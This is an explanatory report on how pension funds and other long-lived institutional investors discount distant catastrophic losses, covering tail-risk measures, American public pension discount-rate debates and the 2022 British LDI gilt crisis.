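# How pension funds, sovereign funds, insurers and endowments treat distant catastrophic risk

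## Discount rates, horizons and tail cut-offs: what behaviour can reveal

Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, insurers and university endowments are institutional investors, which pool money and invest it on other people's behalf. Many have obligations that run for decades, and some expect to exist for ever, so they seem to have a reason to care about improbable, distant disasters such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over very powerful AI. An event that is unlikely in any one year can become likely over a long enough period. The question is whether these investors act as if they care.

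The four kinds of institution serve different people. A pension fund collects contributions from workers and employers and pays retirement incomes, so a 25-year-old who joins today may still be drawing a pension in the 2080s. A sovereign wealth fund belongs to a state, which often funds it from oil or gas revenue, and serves that state's citizens, including those not yet born. Insurers take premiums, pay claims, and answer to policyholders and usually to shareholders. A life policy can run for fifty years, but most cover against storms or accidents lasts for one. An endowment is donated capital that a university invests, spending a little each year on teaching and research for current and future students.

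Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024), who study global catastrophe, argue in *Financing Our Final Hour* that these institutions ought to be guardians of the long term, because an institution that means to last for ever has a special obligation to guard against whatever would destroy it. They also make a financial argument about the "universal owner", an investor so large and diversified that it owns a share of the whole economy. When one company harms others, a universal owner bears the cost elsewhere in its portfolio, so it should want the harm to stop. Kemp and colleagues do not offer this as a prediction. Norway's sovereign fund has the mission of safeguarding wealth for future generations, but most of the money flowing into it comes from oil and gas.

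### What a distant loss is worth today

Anyone who compares money now with money later needs a rate of exchange between the two. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future sum shrinks when an institution converts it into its value today, its present value. For a loss L that falls t years from now, at a discount rate r,

PV = L / (1 + r)^t

A loss of $1 trillion then has these present values:

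| Discount rate | Loss in 30 years | Loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $131 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 3% | $412 billion | $52 billion |
| 2.6% | $463 billion | $77 billion |
| 1% | $742 billion | $370 billion |

At a 7% discount rate, spending $2 billion today to prevent a trillion-dollar loss that is certain to occur in a century would be a bad investment. If the loss had a 1% chance of happening, an institution could sensibly spend at most about $12 million to prevent it.

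Each of these rates has a respectable source. An investor might hope to earn 7% from shares. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) proposes 3% as the standard rate for British public projects over their first 30 years. The 2.6% comes from the prices of very long property leases in the United Kingdom and Singapore, as summarised in NBER's *Discount Rates for the Very Long Run* (2014). When researchers ask people to choose between public benefits for different generations, the answers often imply a rate of about 1% or less, according to the Green Book review's companion volume, *Technical Annexes* (2026).

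Discounting at 7% instead of 1% reduces the present value of a sum due in 30 years by a factor of less than six, and of a sum due in 100 years by a factor of about 320. Freeman and Groom call long appraisals "hypersensitive" to the rate because any error in estimating it compounds every year. For projects that run beyond 125 years, they advise the Treasury to abandon standard rates and analyse the effects on welfare directly. Two institutions with slightly different rates can therefore value outcomes in 2126 very differently, even if nobody at either has thought about that year.

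### Horizons and cut-offs

A low discount rate does no good if the loss never enters the calculation. Two other practices can keep it out.

One is a short horizon, meaning the length of time over which an institution measures, tests or judges its results. A fund that estimates its losses over the next five years gives no weight to year 40, even at a discount rate of zero. An institution's horizon can be far shorter than the term of its obligations. FCLTGlobal, a non-profit organisation that promotes long-term investing, estimates in its *FCLTCompass 2025 Report* that institutional investors' horizons averaged a little over five and a half years in 2024, the longest since the series began in 2009. The lengthening is weak evidence of patience, because FCLTGlobal attributes much of it to the spread of index funds, which trade less by design, and to private investments that lock money up for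 years.

The other practice is a tail cut-off, a probability below which an institution's rules or models stop counting a loss. The most common is value at risk, the loss that an institution has a stated probability of not exceeding over a stated period. If a fund of $100 billion has a one-year value at risk of $20 billion at 99%, it has a 1% chance of losing more than $20 billion in the year. The figure would be the same whether the fund stood to lose $25 billion or everything in that 1% of cases.

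Expected shortfall partly fixes this, since it is the average loss in the worst stated percentage of outcomes. Suppose that in the worst 1% of years the same fund loses $25 billion nine times out of ten and $95 billion the tenth time. Its expected shortfall is $32 billion. If the tenth loss were $50 billion, the expected shortfall would fall to $27.5 billion and the value at risk would not change. The Basel Committee (2016) replaced value at risk with expected shortfall for banks' trading risks to capture "tail risk", the chance of a rare and very large loss.

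Even so, the most extreme events have little effect on expected shortfall. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing all $100 billion would raise the fund's expected shortfall by about $0.7 billion, and only if the modeller included the event. A modeller who works from past returns has no data on human extinction.

The return period, a third way of stating such odds, is the average time between events of a given size. A 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of happening in each year, but people tend to think the term means that such losses come at regular intervals. The US Geological Survey, in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, points out that a house exposed to the 1-in-100-year flood has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. By the same arithmetic, a 1-in-200-year loss has a 39% chance of happening at least once in a century. Under the rule in EIOPA's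 *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, European insurers must hold capital against a loss of that rarity over one year, which is a reasonable period for a firm that can reprice its policies annually. For a university that expects to be teaching in 2126, an annual test at the same level would leave out losses that it has a fair chance of suffering.

### When the money would be useless

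Even an institution with a low discount rate, a long horizon and no cut-off would have a further reason to neglect the very worst outcomes, because its money would be worth nothing afterwards. As Kemp and colleagues put it, "There are no shareholders, churches or universities in a collapsed civilisation". After an extinction, a pension fund would also have no pensioners to pay, and so no shortfall. Nor can the fund buy protection in advance against such outcomes, since no counterparty would be left to pay. Protection is imperfect even against disasters that the financial system survives. The consultancy WTW, in *Thinking Ahead Institute reveals top fifteen extreme risks for investors* (2019), notes that no single asset works against every bad outcome, and that a cheap derivative tends to have conditions so precise that it may fail to pay.

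The arithmetic of this is simple. Let h be the chance, the same every year, that everything the institution exists for comes to an end. A sum due in t years then arrives with probability (1 − h)^t, so its present value per dollar is

((1 − h) / (1 + r))^t

For small h and r this is almost the same as 1 / (1 + r + h)^t, so the hazard works like adding about h to the discount rate. With r at 3% and h at 1%, a payment of $1 trillion in a century is worth $19 billion today instead of $52 billion. Small annual hazards add up. In the *Technical Annexes*, Freeman and Groom calculate that an annual hazard of 0.1% gives a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, 0.7% gives about 50%, and 1% gives about 63%.

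Individual death and human extinction affect discounting differently for long-lived institutions. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model a person who faces a yearly chance m of dying and a yearly chance M that humanity ends. If the person is purely selfish, the two risks affect discounting in the same way, and each year's discount factor is (1 − m)(1 − M). For a family that values its descendants' consumption as much as its own and keeps its numbers constant, births make up for deaths, so m drops out and the factor is 1 − M. A university or a pension fund open to new members is much more like the family. New people replace those who leave, so the mortality of any one generation gives the institution no reason to discount, but extinction does because it would leave no one to replace them.

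Growiec and Prettner conclude that the more danger people perceive, the more impatient they become and the less they will invest in anything with distant benefits, including prevention. The one exception they allow is a measure that people believe would lower the risk, because people could approve it and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time.

That exception is larger than it sounds. Consider a fund that receives $1 billion a year for ever and discounts it at 3%. With a 1% yearly hazard, the income is worth $1 billion / (0.03 + 0.01), or $25 billion. A measure that cut the hazard by half a percentage point would raise this to $28.6 billion, so the fund should be willing to pay up to $3.6 billion for it. At a hazard of 5%, the same half-point cut is worth only $0.8 billion, so greater danger weakens the incentive, which is the paradox. But a measure that halves the hazard is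 worth $3.6 billion at 1% and $5.7 billion at 5%, so greater danger strengthens the incentive. Which case holds depends on whether prevention cuts the hazard by a fixed amount or a fixed proportion, not on the discount rate.

The calculation also shows why a fund might decline to pay for prevention even when it is well worth the money. The fund's $3.6 billion buys safety for everyone, so the other owners of the world's wealth benefit without paying. An investor that only wants to protect its own wealth may hold back because it discounts the future more heavily as the hazard rises, and because it receives only a small share of the benefit of reducing that hazard. A universal owner's only advantage is that its share is larger.

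British government practice shows how the confusion between predicting a catastrophe and preventing one can enter an official rule. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives a standard rate for public projects of 3.5% after inflation: 0.5% for pure time preference (a plain preference for having benefits sooner), 2% because future people are expected to be richer, and 1% for "catastrophic risk". According to a UK government policy paper, a high value of that last term implies that society should consume relatively more in the near term. So an official who became more worried about catastrophe, and raised the term accordingly, would find it harder to justify a long-lived project to prevent one.

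Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to stop reading the term this way, and their reasons also apply to private institutions. They argue that a hazard belongs in the discount rate only if it is constant and nothing the decision-maker does can change it. Otherwise the analyst should model it directly. Growiec and Prettner make the same distinction in their earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), adding the background chance of extinction from asteroids, pandemics and the like to the discount rate but treating the adoption of dangerous AI as a choice. Freeman and Groom also argue that most catastrophes leave survivors, and that poor survivors value an extra dollar more than rich ones do. The chance of such a disaster therefore makes provision for it more valuable, which lowers the proper discount rate. For projects that pay off in a disaster, such as pandemic preparedness, they propose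 1.5% in place of 3%, which would raise the present value of a trillion-dollar benefit 30 years away from $412 billion to $640 billion.

A long-lived investor that took both kinds of disaster seriously would thus hold larger reserves against disasters that leave survivors. Reserves are useless against disasters that leave none, where only prevention helps.

### Where concern could show

An institution's prices, reserves, holdings, contracts and votes imply its priorities. This revealed behaviour is stronger evidence than the values it publishes, because it involves giving something up.

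1. Valuation. An institution that cared would choose a discount rate to suit the certainty of what it has promised, and keep it when a higher one would flatter the accounts. It would also count catastrophic losses separately, with probabilities attached, and not leave them to an unexplained margin in the rate.

2. Reserves. Concern would look like capital above the legal minimum and stress tests (estimates of what a portfolio would lose in a chosen bad scenario) that run for as long as the obligations do. At least one scenario would be bad enough to threaten the institution's survival. This kind of concern is for the institution itself, and it is useful only in disasters that leave somebody to pay.

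3. Holdings. The institution would own less of the companies whose work adds to the danger, or put money into reducing it, and accept some cost for doing so. Selling shares is an ambiguous sign. A planet-wide risk follows the investor into every other holding, and Kemp and colleagues find that past sales have done negligible financial damage to tobacco, gambling and arms companies, since the shares merely pass to another owner. They see the effect of such campaigns in stigma and in the regulation that can follow.

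4. Contracts. An insurer could make cover conditional on safety measures or charge more for dangerous conduct. It could also write an exclusion, wording that removes a kind of loss from the policy. An exclusion is good evidence that the insurer has noticed a risk, and that it wants the risk to be somebody else's. For pension funds and endowments the telling contracts are those with the managers they hire, and above all the period over which they judge and pay them.

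5. Votes and lobbying. Here concern would take the form of votes for safety resolutions against the advice of management, and of requests to governments for rules that bind every company, including the profitable ones in the portfolio.

These signs are evidence of different things. The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Systemic risk* (2024) separates work that makes a portfolio more resilient from investment and stewardship that reduce the risk in the system. Stewardship is an investor's use of votes, meetings and public statements to influence the companies it owns. A fund can do a lot of resilience work without changing the probability of catastrophe. For extinction risk, high reserves are nearly irrelevant as evidence, and a single costly vote deserves more attention.

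### Reading concern from behaviour

A fund's behaviour is sometimes weak evidence of how much it cares about distant catastrophe, and its discount rate is the weakest evidence, though the most tempting to use. Accountants, regulators and actuaries often set the rate, and it combines several factors. Only half a point of the Treasury's 3.5% rate reflects the view that a benefit matters less because it comes later. A fund may use a high rate because it forecasts large rises in share prices, or a low one because a regulator requires it.

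Market rates have the same defect. Freeman and Groom note in the *Technical Annexes* that an economist who infers impatience from returns cannot tell a real preference for the present from a mistaken assumption about growth, risk or taxes. Saving is no better a guide. People who care about the next generation in general, and not only about their own children, benefit when other families save, but no family takes that benefit into account. In a model by the economist Nesje that the *Technical Annexes* describe, raising this wider concern to 10–20% above the level inferred from saving lowers the efficient discount rate by some 20–40%. The size of the effect depends on the model, but its direction is fairly clear, so people may care more about the future than their savings suggest. Market rates can also be high because investors are worried about the future. The economists Chow, Halperin and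 Mazlish argue that real interest rates would be high if investors expected advanced AI soon, whether they expected it to be safe or ruinous.

Fiduciary duty, the legal duty to manage money in the interest of those it is held for, also limits what managers can do. Trustees often cite it when they refuse to exclude a company or sector, but how far it binds them is disputed. Kemp and colleagues report legal opinion in several jurisdictions that trustees may exclude companies, and even that the law may require them to consider their effect on the world, since their beneficiaries' returns depend on a healthy economy. But a trustee who receives cautious legal advice could care a good deal about catastrophe and still vote with management every time.

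An institution's limited means also make its behaviour harder to interpret. A fund with 0.1% of a company's shares cannot change the company's conduct alone, and one that invests through an index cannot readily sell. Such a fund may do nothing because it is indifferent, because it has lost hope, or because it sensibly judges that the effort would be wasted. Action deserves some suspicion too, because a popular exclusion may cost nothing and bring good press. The strongest evidence is a choice that the institution was free to make either way, at some cost to itself, and that other institutions in the same position made differently.

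## American public pension funds: discounting promises at the hoped-for return

American state and city pension funds have more freedom than most long-lived institutions to choose their own discount rate. Nearly all of them run defined benefit plans, which pay retired workers an income for life based on salary and years of service, regardless of how the plan's investments perform. At the start of 2024, 86% of American public-sector employees had access to such a plan, against about 15% of private-sector employees, according to Giesecke (2025), *Status and Trends of Unfunded Liabilities of State and Local Pension Funds*.

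### From decades of promises to one figure

An actuary starts from the members' ages, salaries and years of service. Using assumptions about pay rises, inflation, retirement and death, the actuary projects what the fund will pay in each future year for work that members have already done. Discounting every payment and adding up the results gives the fund's liability:

Liability = B₁/(1 + r) + B₂/(1 + r)² + B₃/(1 + r)³ + …

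Here B₁ is the total benefits due next year, B₂ the total due the year after, and r the discount rate. The fund's funded ratio is its assets divided by its liability, and its shortfall is the liability minus the assets.

A $1 million payment due in 30 years adds about $135,000 to the liability at a discount rate of 6.9% and about $267,000 at 4.5%.

The Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules for American states and cities, lets a fund discount its promised pensions at the return it expects to earn on its investments over the long run. The main limit is that a fund whose assets would run out before it had paid its current members must discount the payments after that date at the yield on high-quality municipal bonds.

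The rule makes the reported size of a debt depend on how the debtor invests. Suppose two cities each owe $1 million in 30 years and each have $135,000 set aside. One keeps the money in Treasury bonds that yield 4.5%, so it reports a liability of $267,000 and a funded ratio of 51%. The other holds mostly shares and expects to earn 6.9%, so it reports a liability of $135,000 and a funded ratio of 100%. If the first city sells its bonds and buys the second city's portfolio, its reported shortfall disappears, although it still owes $1 million and has $135,000.

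### The economists' objection and the funds' reply

Finance professors Robert Novy-Marx and Joshua Rauh attacked this practice in papers published in 2009 and 2011, and Giesecke and Rauh (2024) restate the argument in *State and Local Pension Funds 2022*. A government owes its pensioners the same amount whatever the fund earns, and the law strongly protects their claims. A pension promise is therefore a kind of government debt, and the right discount rate is the one investors apply to payments they regard as safe, which in the United States is the yield on Treasury bonds. "You have risky assets backing up risk-free liabilities," Rauh says in *Public pensions are mixing risky investments with unrealistic predictions*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

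Shares have a higher expected return than Treasury bonds because their owners may lose money, often when money is scarcest. A fund that discounts at the expected return counts this extra return in advance but leaves the risk out of the liability. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees and the country's largest, believes its long-run return is as likely to fall below 6.8% as to exceed it (*2024 Annual Review of Funding Levels and Risks*). A plan that is exactly 100% funded at that rate therefore has about an even chance of running short unless someone adds money.

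Rauh's argument is about measurement. He does not conclude that funds should own only Treasury bonds, and he accepts that they would be worse off if they had missed the stock market's gains.

The funds and many actuaries reply that a government does not close. A company can fail and leave its pensioners with whatever is in the fund, but a state can keep collecting taxes and wait for markets to recover. On this view, the discount rate is mainly a budgeting tool for estimating how much to put aside this year, and a low rate makes today's taxpayers pay too much. A city that set aside $267,000 for the $1 million payment and then earned 6.9% a year would have nearly $2 million after 30 years. Today's taxpayers would have paid almost twice what was needed, and later taxpayers would benefit from the surplus.

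Recent returns give this reply some support. The *Public Retirement Systems Study* from NCPERS, an association of the funds, reports average ten-year returns of 7.5% among funds whose financial years ended in the first half of 2025. CalPERS earned 6.81% a year over the 20 years to June 2026, almost exactly the rate it now assumes. But it assumed 7.5% as recently as a decade ago. CalPERS says its higher assumed rates in those years overstated its funded status and held down employers' contributions.

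CalPERS also uses a much lower rate itself when a city ends its contract with the fund. The city must pay enough to cover its workers' pensions in full, and CalPERS discounts those pensions at bond yields, about 4.5% in November 2024. CalPERS says this is because the departing city will no longer have to make up any shortfall. The usual 6.8% rate works only if taxpayers will pay more when investments earn less than expected. At 4.5%, a typical plan that was 75% funded at the usual rate would have been only 50–55% funded.

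The two sides are partly answering different questions. The expected return is a defensible guide to how much a lasting government should contribute this year, while discounting at a bond yield better measures how much it owes. Using one rate for both causes problems. Since February 2023 an actuarial standard has required funds to disclose a second liability figure, calculated from the yields on safe bonds. Giesecke expects little effect on what governments contribute, because the new figure determines neither their contributions nor their official accounts.

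### The size of the shortfall

The average fund assumed a return of 6.9% in 2026, according to *State of Pensions 2026* (2026), a survey of 253 state and local plans by the non-profit Equable Institute. The median among the 100 largest plans was 7.0%, according to the actuarial firm Milliman's *Public Pension Funding Index August 2026* (2026). In Equable Institute's survey, the rates for plans open to new members ranged from 5.25% at two Kentucky plans to 7.75% at the Chicago Transit Authority's plan.

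The trade magazine Chief Investment Officer reports Milliman's latest monthly estimate in *Public Pension Funded Ratios Decline to 87.4% in September*. Pension Policy International's *Unfunded U.S. public pension liabilities fall for fourth year in a row* gives an estimate by the rating agency Moody's, which discounts at the yields on high-quality bonds.

| Date of figures | Estimate | Discount rate | Funded ratio | Shortfall |
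|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of fiscal 2023 | Giesecke, funds' own basis | 6.86% | 75.3% | $1.64 trillion |
| End of fiscal 2023 | Giesecke, Treasury yields | 3.83% | 52.2% | $4.58 trillion |
| June 2024 | Moody's, in Pension Policy International | above 5% | not given | about $2.5 trillion |
| Fiscal 2025 | Equable Institute, funds' own basis | about 6.9% | 81.2% | $1.37 trillion |
| Fiscal 2026 (estimate) | Equable Institute, funds' own basis | 6.9% | 85.0% | $1.13 trillion |
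| 30 September 2026 | Milliman, in Chief Investment Officer, funds' own basis | 7.0% (median) | 87.4% | $877 billion |

The samples differ, so the rows do not form one series. Governments' published accounts also lag behind the market, which probably explains why *State and local governments report $1.55 trillion in net pension liabilities* (Christensen and Myers, 2026) gives a much higher total in November 2026 than Equable or Milliman. Raising Milliman's liability in the same proportion as Giesecke's rose in 2023 gives a rough estimate of the September 2026 shortfall at Treasury yields. The shortfall increases from $877 billion to nearly $4 trillion, or somewhat less if yields have risen since 2023.

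A change in yields can make the two kinds of estimate move in opposite directions. In fiscal 2022 the funds lost 3.2% on their investments, and the shortfall they reported grew from $1.08 trillion to $1.57 trillion. Giesecke and Rauh found that the shortfall measured at Treasury yields shrank from $6.50 trillion to $5.12 trillion. Yields had risen, so a state would have needed far less money than a year earlier to buy enough safe bonds to cover its pensions. Budget planners can fairly object to a measure that moves this much, but the fall in the cost of covering pensions with safe bonds was real, and the funds' own accounts could not reflect it.

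### Who pays when the return does not come

The accounting rule gives boards a reason to assume high returns. If a board cuts its assumed return from 6.9% to 6.4%, the reported value of that $1 million payment rises by 15%, and the board has to ask taxpayers for more money straight away. Moving from bonds into private equity lets it defend a higher rate and ask for less. The officials of the day enjoy lower contributions if the investments do well, but any shortfall has to be made up later.

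*Public Pension Plan Investment Return Assumptions* (2024), from NASRA, the association of state pension administrators, states that a lasting shortfall in returns has to lead to higher contributions, lower benefits or both. Employers paid 9.3% of payroll into public pension plans in 2001 and pay 31.8% in 2026, according to Equable Institute. Of that 31.8%, 9.4 points cover the pensions that workers are earning now and 22.4 points go towards accumulated debt. Today's taxpayers are paying for decisions that boards and legislatures made a generation ago, though low returns are only one cause of the debt.

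Younger workers have also borne some of the cost. A California law that took effect in 2013 reduced pensions for new employees, partly to help employers manage the expense. CalPERS estimates that the benefits new members earn cost local agencies 39% less on average than benefits under the older terms, and 48% less for police officers, firefighters and other safety staff.

Some evidence suggests that funds respond to the incentive, but it does not show how much of their risk-taking the accounting rule causes. SIEPR reports that Rauh and Giesecke found public funds have taken more risk over the past 30 years, and that those with the lowest funded ratios invested more aggressively. Rauh attributes this partly to an effort to make up lost ground and partly to the accounting rule. An underfunded plan might take such risks under any rule. CalPERS offers a simpler explanation of the trend, that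 safe yields have been below its discount rate since the early 1990s and funds therefore had to take more risk, accept lower expected returns, or do some of each. By 2025 private equity, real estate, hedge funds and other alternatives made up 32.2% of public pension assets, and many of these have no daily market price. Equable calculates that the share of assets valued by appraisal rose from an average of 9.0% in 2001–2007 to 27.1%. Part of the improvement in funded ratios therefore depends on estimates that may prove too high.

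However, boards lowered their average assumed return from 7.31% in fiscal 2014 to 6.71% in fiscal 2022, although every cut made their accounts look worse. Equable traced the causes of $1.33 trillion of the shortfall at the end of 2024 and attributed 36% of it, the largest single share, to changes in actuarial assumptions. By making these changes, boards in effect admitted to debts that their earlier assumptions had hidden. Texas, Tennessee, Michigan and several other states also made extra payments into their funds in fiscal 2023. Giesecke's average rose to 6.86% that year, the first increase after eight years of decline, and he suspects that boards gave in to pressure once interest rates were higher. CalPERS disagrees about the general direction, noting that the vast majority of public plans kept or reduced their rates.

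### How the funds test for bad years

The most common tests are short and mild. Milliman projects the 100 largest plans one year ahead, assuming that each earns its assumed return, seven points more, or seven points less. In the lowest case, the median plan would earn nothing, and the combined funded ratio would fall from 87.4% to 83.4% by September 2027. Actual returns have recently been worse than that. The median public plan lost 9.5% in the year to June 2022, according to *How Your Public DB Plan Compares*, by the investment consultancy Callan. After conflict in the Middle East escalated in March 2026, the combined ratio fell from 87.0% to 83.7% in a single month, according to Milliman's *Public Pension Funding Index April 2026* (2026).

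Some consultants look much further ahead. For Nebraska's State Patrol plan, which assumes a 6.9% annual return, Aon projects average annual returns over 10 and 30 years and shows the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The 5th percentile over 30 years is 4.0% a year. A fund that set aside $135,000 for the $1 million payment and earned 4.0% would end up with about $438,000, less than half of what it owed. Aon's chart doesn't show how bad the worst 5% of outcomes could be.

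Outside critics run harsher stress tests. *State and local pension plans have $1.48 trillion in debt*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that campaigns for pension reform, estimated that one recession could raise the national shortfall to as much as $2.74 trillion by 2026. The recession did not come and the shortfall fell, but that does not invalidate the test. Even this severe case assumes only an ordinary recession of the kind that happens every decade or so.

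### CalPERS

CalPERS had 2.4 million members, $637.1 billion in assets and a funded ratio of 85% in June 2026 (CalPERS 2026). Its board reconsiders the asset mix and the actuarial assumptions together every four years, with a review halfway through (CalPERS 2025). Each year, its actuaries compare results with the assumptions and adjust later contributions to absorb the difference. They phase in gains and losses over five years, after a delay, so returns for the year to June 2026 will first affect the contributions of California's cities and counties in 2028–29.

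The board must also consider lowering the discount rate when the return beats it by more than two percentage points. Lowering the rate would use part of the gain to make the fund less dependent on future returns. Staff told a CalPERS committee in September 2025 that the 11.6% return in the year to June had triggered this review. The rate was still 6.8% in July 2026, when CalPERS announced a return of 14.8% and scheduled another review for that September.

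After the 2025 gain, the board had about as much freedom to lower its discount rate as a pension board gets, but it kept the rate unchanged. Lowering it would have cost least then, though it would still have raised contributions for employers, some of whom were already asking for more time to pay.

CalPERS's tests are better than most. They consider a year with a return below −4.4%, which has a 16% chance, and a year with a return below −15.6%, which has a chance of roughly 2.5%. Over a 30-year career, a member has about an even chance of seeing the more severe case at least once. CalPERS lost nearly a quarter of the value of its investments in the year to June 2009. If returns followed the bell curve that these probabilities imply, a loss of that size would occur about once in 300 years.

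CalPERS simulates 5,000 investment histories and counts how often each plan's funded ratio falls below 50% within 30 years. It thinks contributions would strain employers' budgets at that level. As of 2024, the estimated chance was 17.2% for the main plan for state employees and between 20% and 25% for 122 local plans. Few investors publish a 30-year probability of serious trouble, and CalPERS deserves credit for doing so.

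The simulation draws its returns from the expected return, volatility and correlation of each kind of asset, and these inputs do not account for rare disasters. Its 5,000 histories are enough to include them. If the modellers added a catastrophe with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year, it would occur in about 15 of the histories.

### Relying on the taxpayer for ever

A discount rate near 7% reflects a forecast of returns more than indifference to the 2070s, and the same trustees would probably use 4.5% if they held only bonds. But the rate does make distant payments look small in the funds' accounts. At 6.9%, a $1 million payment due in 50 years adds only $36,000 to the liability. Even at Treasury yields, Giesecke puts the average duration of the funds' liabilities, roughly the average wait until payment, at 11 years.

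The reply that governments do not close assumes that taxpayers could cover a pension shortfall even after a catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues see permanence as a reason to guard against catastrophe, whereas American pension funds take the permanence of their sponsors as a reason to hold riskier assets and set aside less money, with taxpayers as their reserve. This is sensible for most bad decades, because a state can spread the cost of a crash over many years more easily than a retired teacher can. But a war or pandemic bad enough to ruin a state's tax base would also ruin the fund's investments, so the fund would most need taxpayers' money when they were least able to pay. Lipton (2026), in *Look beyond funded ratios for hidden pension risks*, warns of a milder version, in which risky assumptions and correlated investments force governments to pay more during the next downturn.

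This does not show that the trustees would be indifferent to a catastrophe that threatened the state itself. They may think, with some justification, that preventing one is the government's job. Their votes as shareholders, including at AI developers, are better evidence of whether they care about such a risk.

Their measures of risk would nonetheless misrepresent some disasters. The mortality risk that worries CalPERS is that members will live longer than it projected, since it must then pay them for longer. A pandemic that killed many pensioners early would reduce the liability, and if markets recovered quickly the funded ratio could rise. Equable Institute does consider that AI could affect investments, tax revenue and benefits at once. In its bad case, AI disappoints investors and weakens tax revenue, while medical advances still lengthen lives. Pensions would then cost more and states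 would have less money to pay them, but the scenario assumes that both the states and the pensioners survive.

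## British and Dutch pension funds: market discount rates and the 2022 gilt crisis

Unlike American public funds, British company pension funds and Dutch pension funds calculate what they owe by discounting promised pensions at current market interest rates on very safe borrowing, whatever return they expect on their own investments. British funds usually start from the yield on gilts, the British government's bonds. Dutch funds use swap rates. In an interest-rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate for, say, 30 years and the other pays whatever the short-term rate turns out to be. The swap rate is the fixed rate at which the two sides are willing to trade.

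Under this method, the value of a fund's liability changes every day. Suppose a Dutch fund owes €1 million in 30 years. The 30-year swap rate was 3.08% in mid-2026, according to ING CDC Pensioenfonds' *Interest rates Q2 2026* (2026). At that rate, the liability is worth about €400,000 today. If the rate fell by one percentage point, it would be worth about €540,000, and a fund that held only shares would have to report a third more debt with no gain to offset it. To avoid this, funds buy assets that gain value when long-term rates fall, such as long-dated bonds or swaps in which they receive the fixed rate.

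Few funds hedge completely, so their solvency still depends on interest rates. ABP, the Dutch civil servants' fund, lost 1.6% on its investments in 2025, yet its funded ratio rose from 111.7% to 123.5% because higher interest rates shrank its liability (European Pensions, *Netherlands' ABP bolstered by higher interest rate in 2025 despite -1.6% return*). An American fund with a fixed 6.9% discount rate would have reported a worse funding position after the same loss.

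Dutch rules test solvency over a single year. A fund needs a funded ratio high enough to leave only a 2.5% chance of falling below 100% within that year (Jansen 2023, *Long-term Investors, Demand Shifts, and Yields*). CalPERS tests two bad years, and the harsher one has roughly the same odds.

Like the American funds' rates, a market rate is weak evidence of how much a fund cares about the distant future. A pension payment of £1 million due in 50 years was worth £551,000 when discounted at 1.2%, the 30-year gilt yield at the start of 2022. At 4% it is worth £141,000. British trustees did not become less concerned about the 2070s when yields rose that year. Using a market rate does show that a fund is willing to report its debt at what it would cost to make it safe, even when that figure is embarrassing.

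### Hedging with borrowed money

British funds call their version of this hedging liability-driven investment (LDI). By 2022 they had more than £1 trillion in LDI strategies, according to a letter from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee (Cunliffe, 2022).

A pension fund with a deficit wants gilts to protect it against falling yields, but also shares, whose higher expected returns might close the gap. Borrowing lets it have both. Suppose a pension fund has promises worth £100 million and assets of £90 million. It keeps £60 million in shares and other investments and puts £30 million into an LDI fund. The LDI fund borrows another £30 million from banks and owns £60 million of long-dated gilts. It borrows through repo, selling gilts to a bank and agreeing to buy them back later at a slightly higher price. If the LDI fund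 fails to pay, the bank can keep the gilts.

Yields now rise and long gilts lose 30% of their value, the same fall as in Cunliffe's illustration. The scheme's liability is equally sensitive to yields and, for simplicity, its other investments hold their value.

| £ million | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of promised pensions | 100 | 70 |
| Shares and other investments | 60 | 60 |
| Gilts in the LDI fund | 60 | 42 |
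| LDI fund's borrowing | 30 | 30 |
| LDI fund's own capital | 30 | 12 |
| Scheme's surplus or deficit | −10 | +2 |

The scheme is £12 million better off. But its LDI fund's gilts, which used to be worth twice the fund's capital, are now worth three and a half times as much as its capital, and a further fall of about 29% in gilt prices would wipe the fund out. To get back to two times, the fund must either get £9 million in cash from the scheme or sell £18 million of gilts and repay debt.

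A large scheme can sell shares or other bonds and deliver the cash quickly. Small schemes usually invest through pooled LDI funds, whose managers have to collect money from many sets of trustees. This takes longer, though the delay does no harm in an ordinary month.

### September 2022

Long-dated gilt yields rose by about 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) on Thursday 22 September 2022, the day of a Bank of England interest-rate decision. On Friday the government announced a growth plan with large tax cuts, and yields rose by another 30 basis points. On Monday the 30-year yield rose by about 50 basis points. LDI managers told the Bank that if conditions got worse they would have to sell gilts, which implied at least £50 billion of extra sales in a short time, compared with recent average trading in long gilts of £12 billion a day.

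Yields fell on Tuesday morning and then climbed 67 basis points by the evening. Several LDI managers warned that many of their funds would probably owe more than they owned and would have to start winding up the next morning. The banks that had lent to the funds would have taken the gilts and probably sold them. Each sale would have pushed yields up further and exhausted the capital of more funds.

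Bank staff designed a rescue overnight, and late on Wednesday morning the Bank announced that it would buy long gilts until 14 October, on whatever scale the market needed. The Treasury agreed to cover any losses. The 30-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day. The Bank had set a limit of £5 billion a day but bought only £3.7 billion in its first six auctions, so the announcement seems to have had more effect than the purchases. The Bank expanded its operations on 10 and 11 October. Most of the gilts it bought came from LDI managers, according to Pensions Age's *Risk of LDI funds triggering 'fire sale' in gilt markets 'significantly reduced'*.

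The 30-year gilt yield had risen by 160 basis points in a few days. In data going back to 2000, the largest one-day rise before the crisis was 29 basis points, and the crisis produced two days above 35. The four-day rise was more than twice the previous record, set in the market panic of March 2020. When the Bank tested in 2018 whether the pension schemes that used the most derivatives could meet demands for cash, it assumed an immediate rise of up to 100 basis points. Cunliffe notes that other tests stopped at the same level. He confirmed to MPs that the Bank had not stress-tested the LDI funds themselves, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*.

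The funds' tail cut-off of 100 basis points came from about two decades of fairly calm history. It was more than three times the worst day in that record, so it was not reckless by that standard. But the record started in 2000 and left out the inflation of the 1970s, and the funds had promised pensions that would run into the 2070s.

### Short of cash, not short of money

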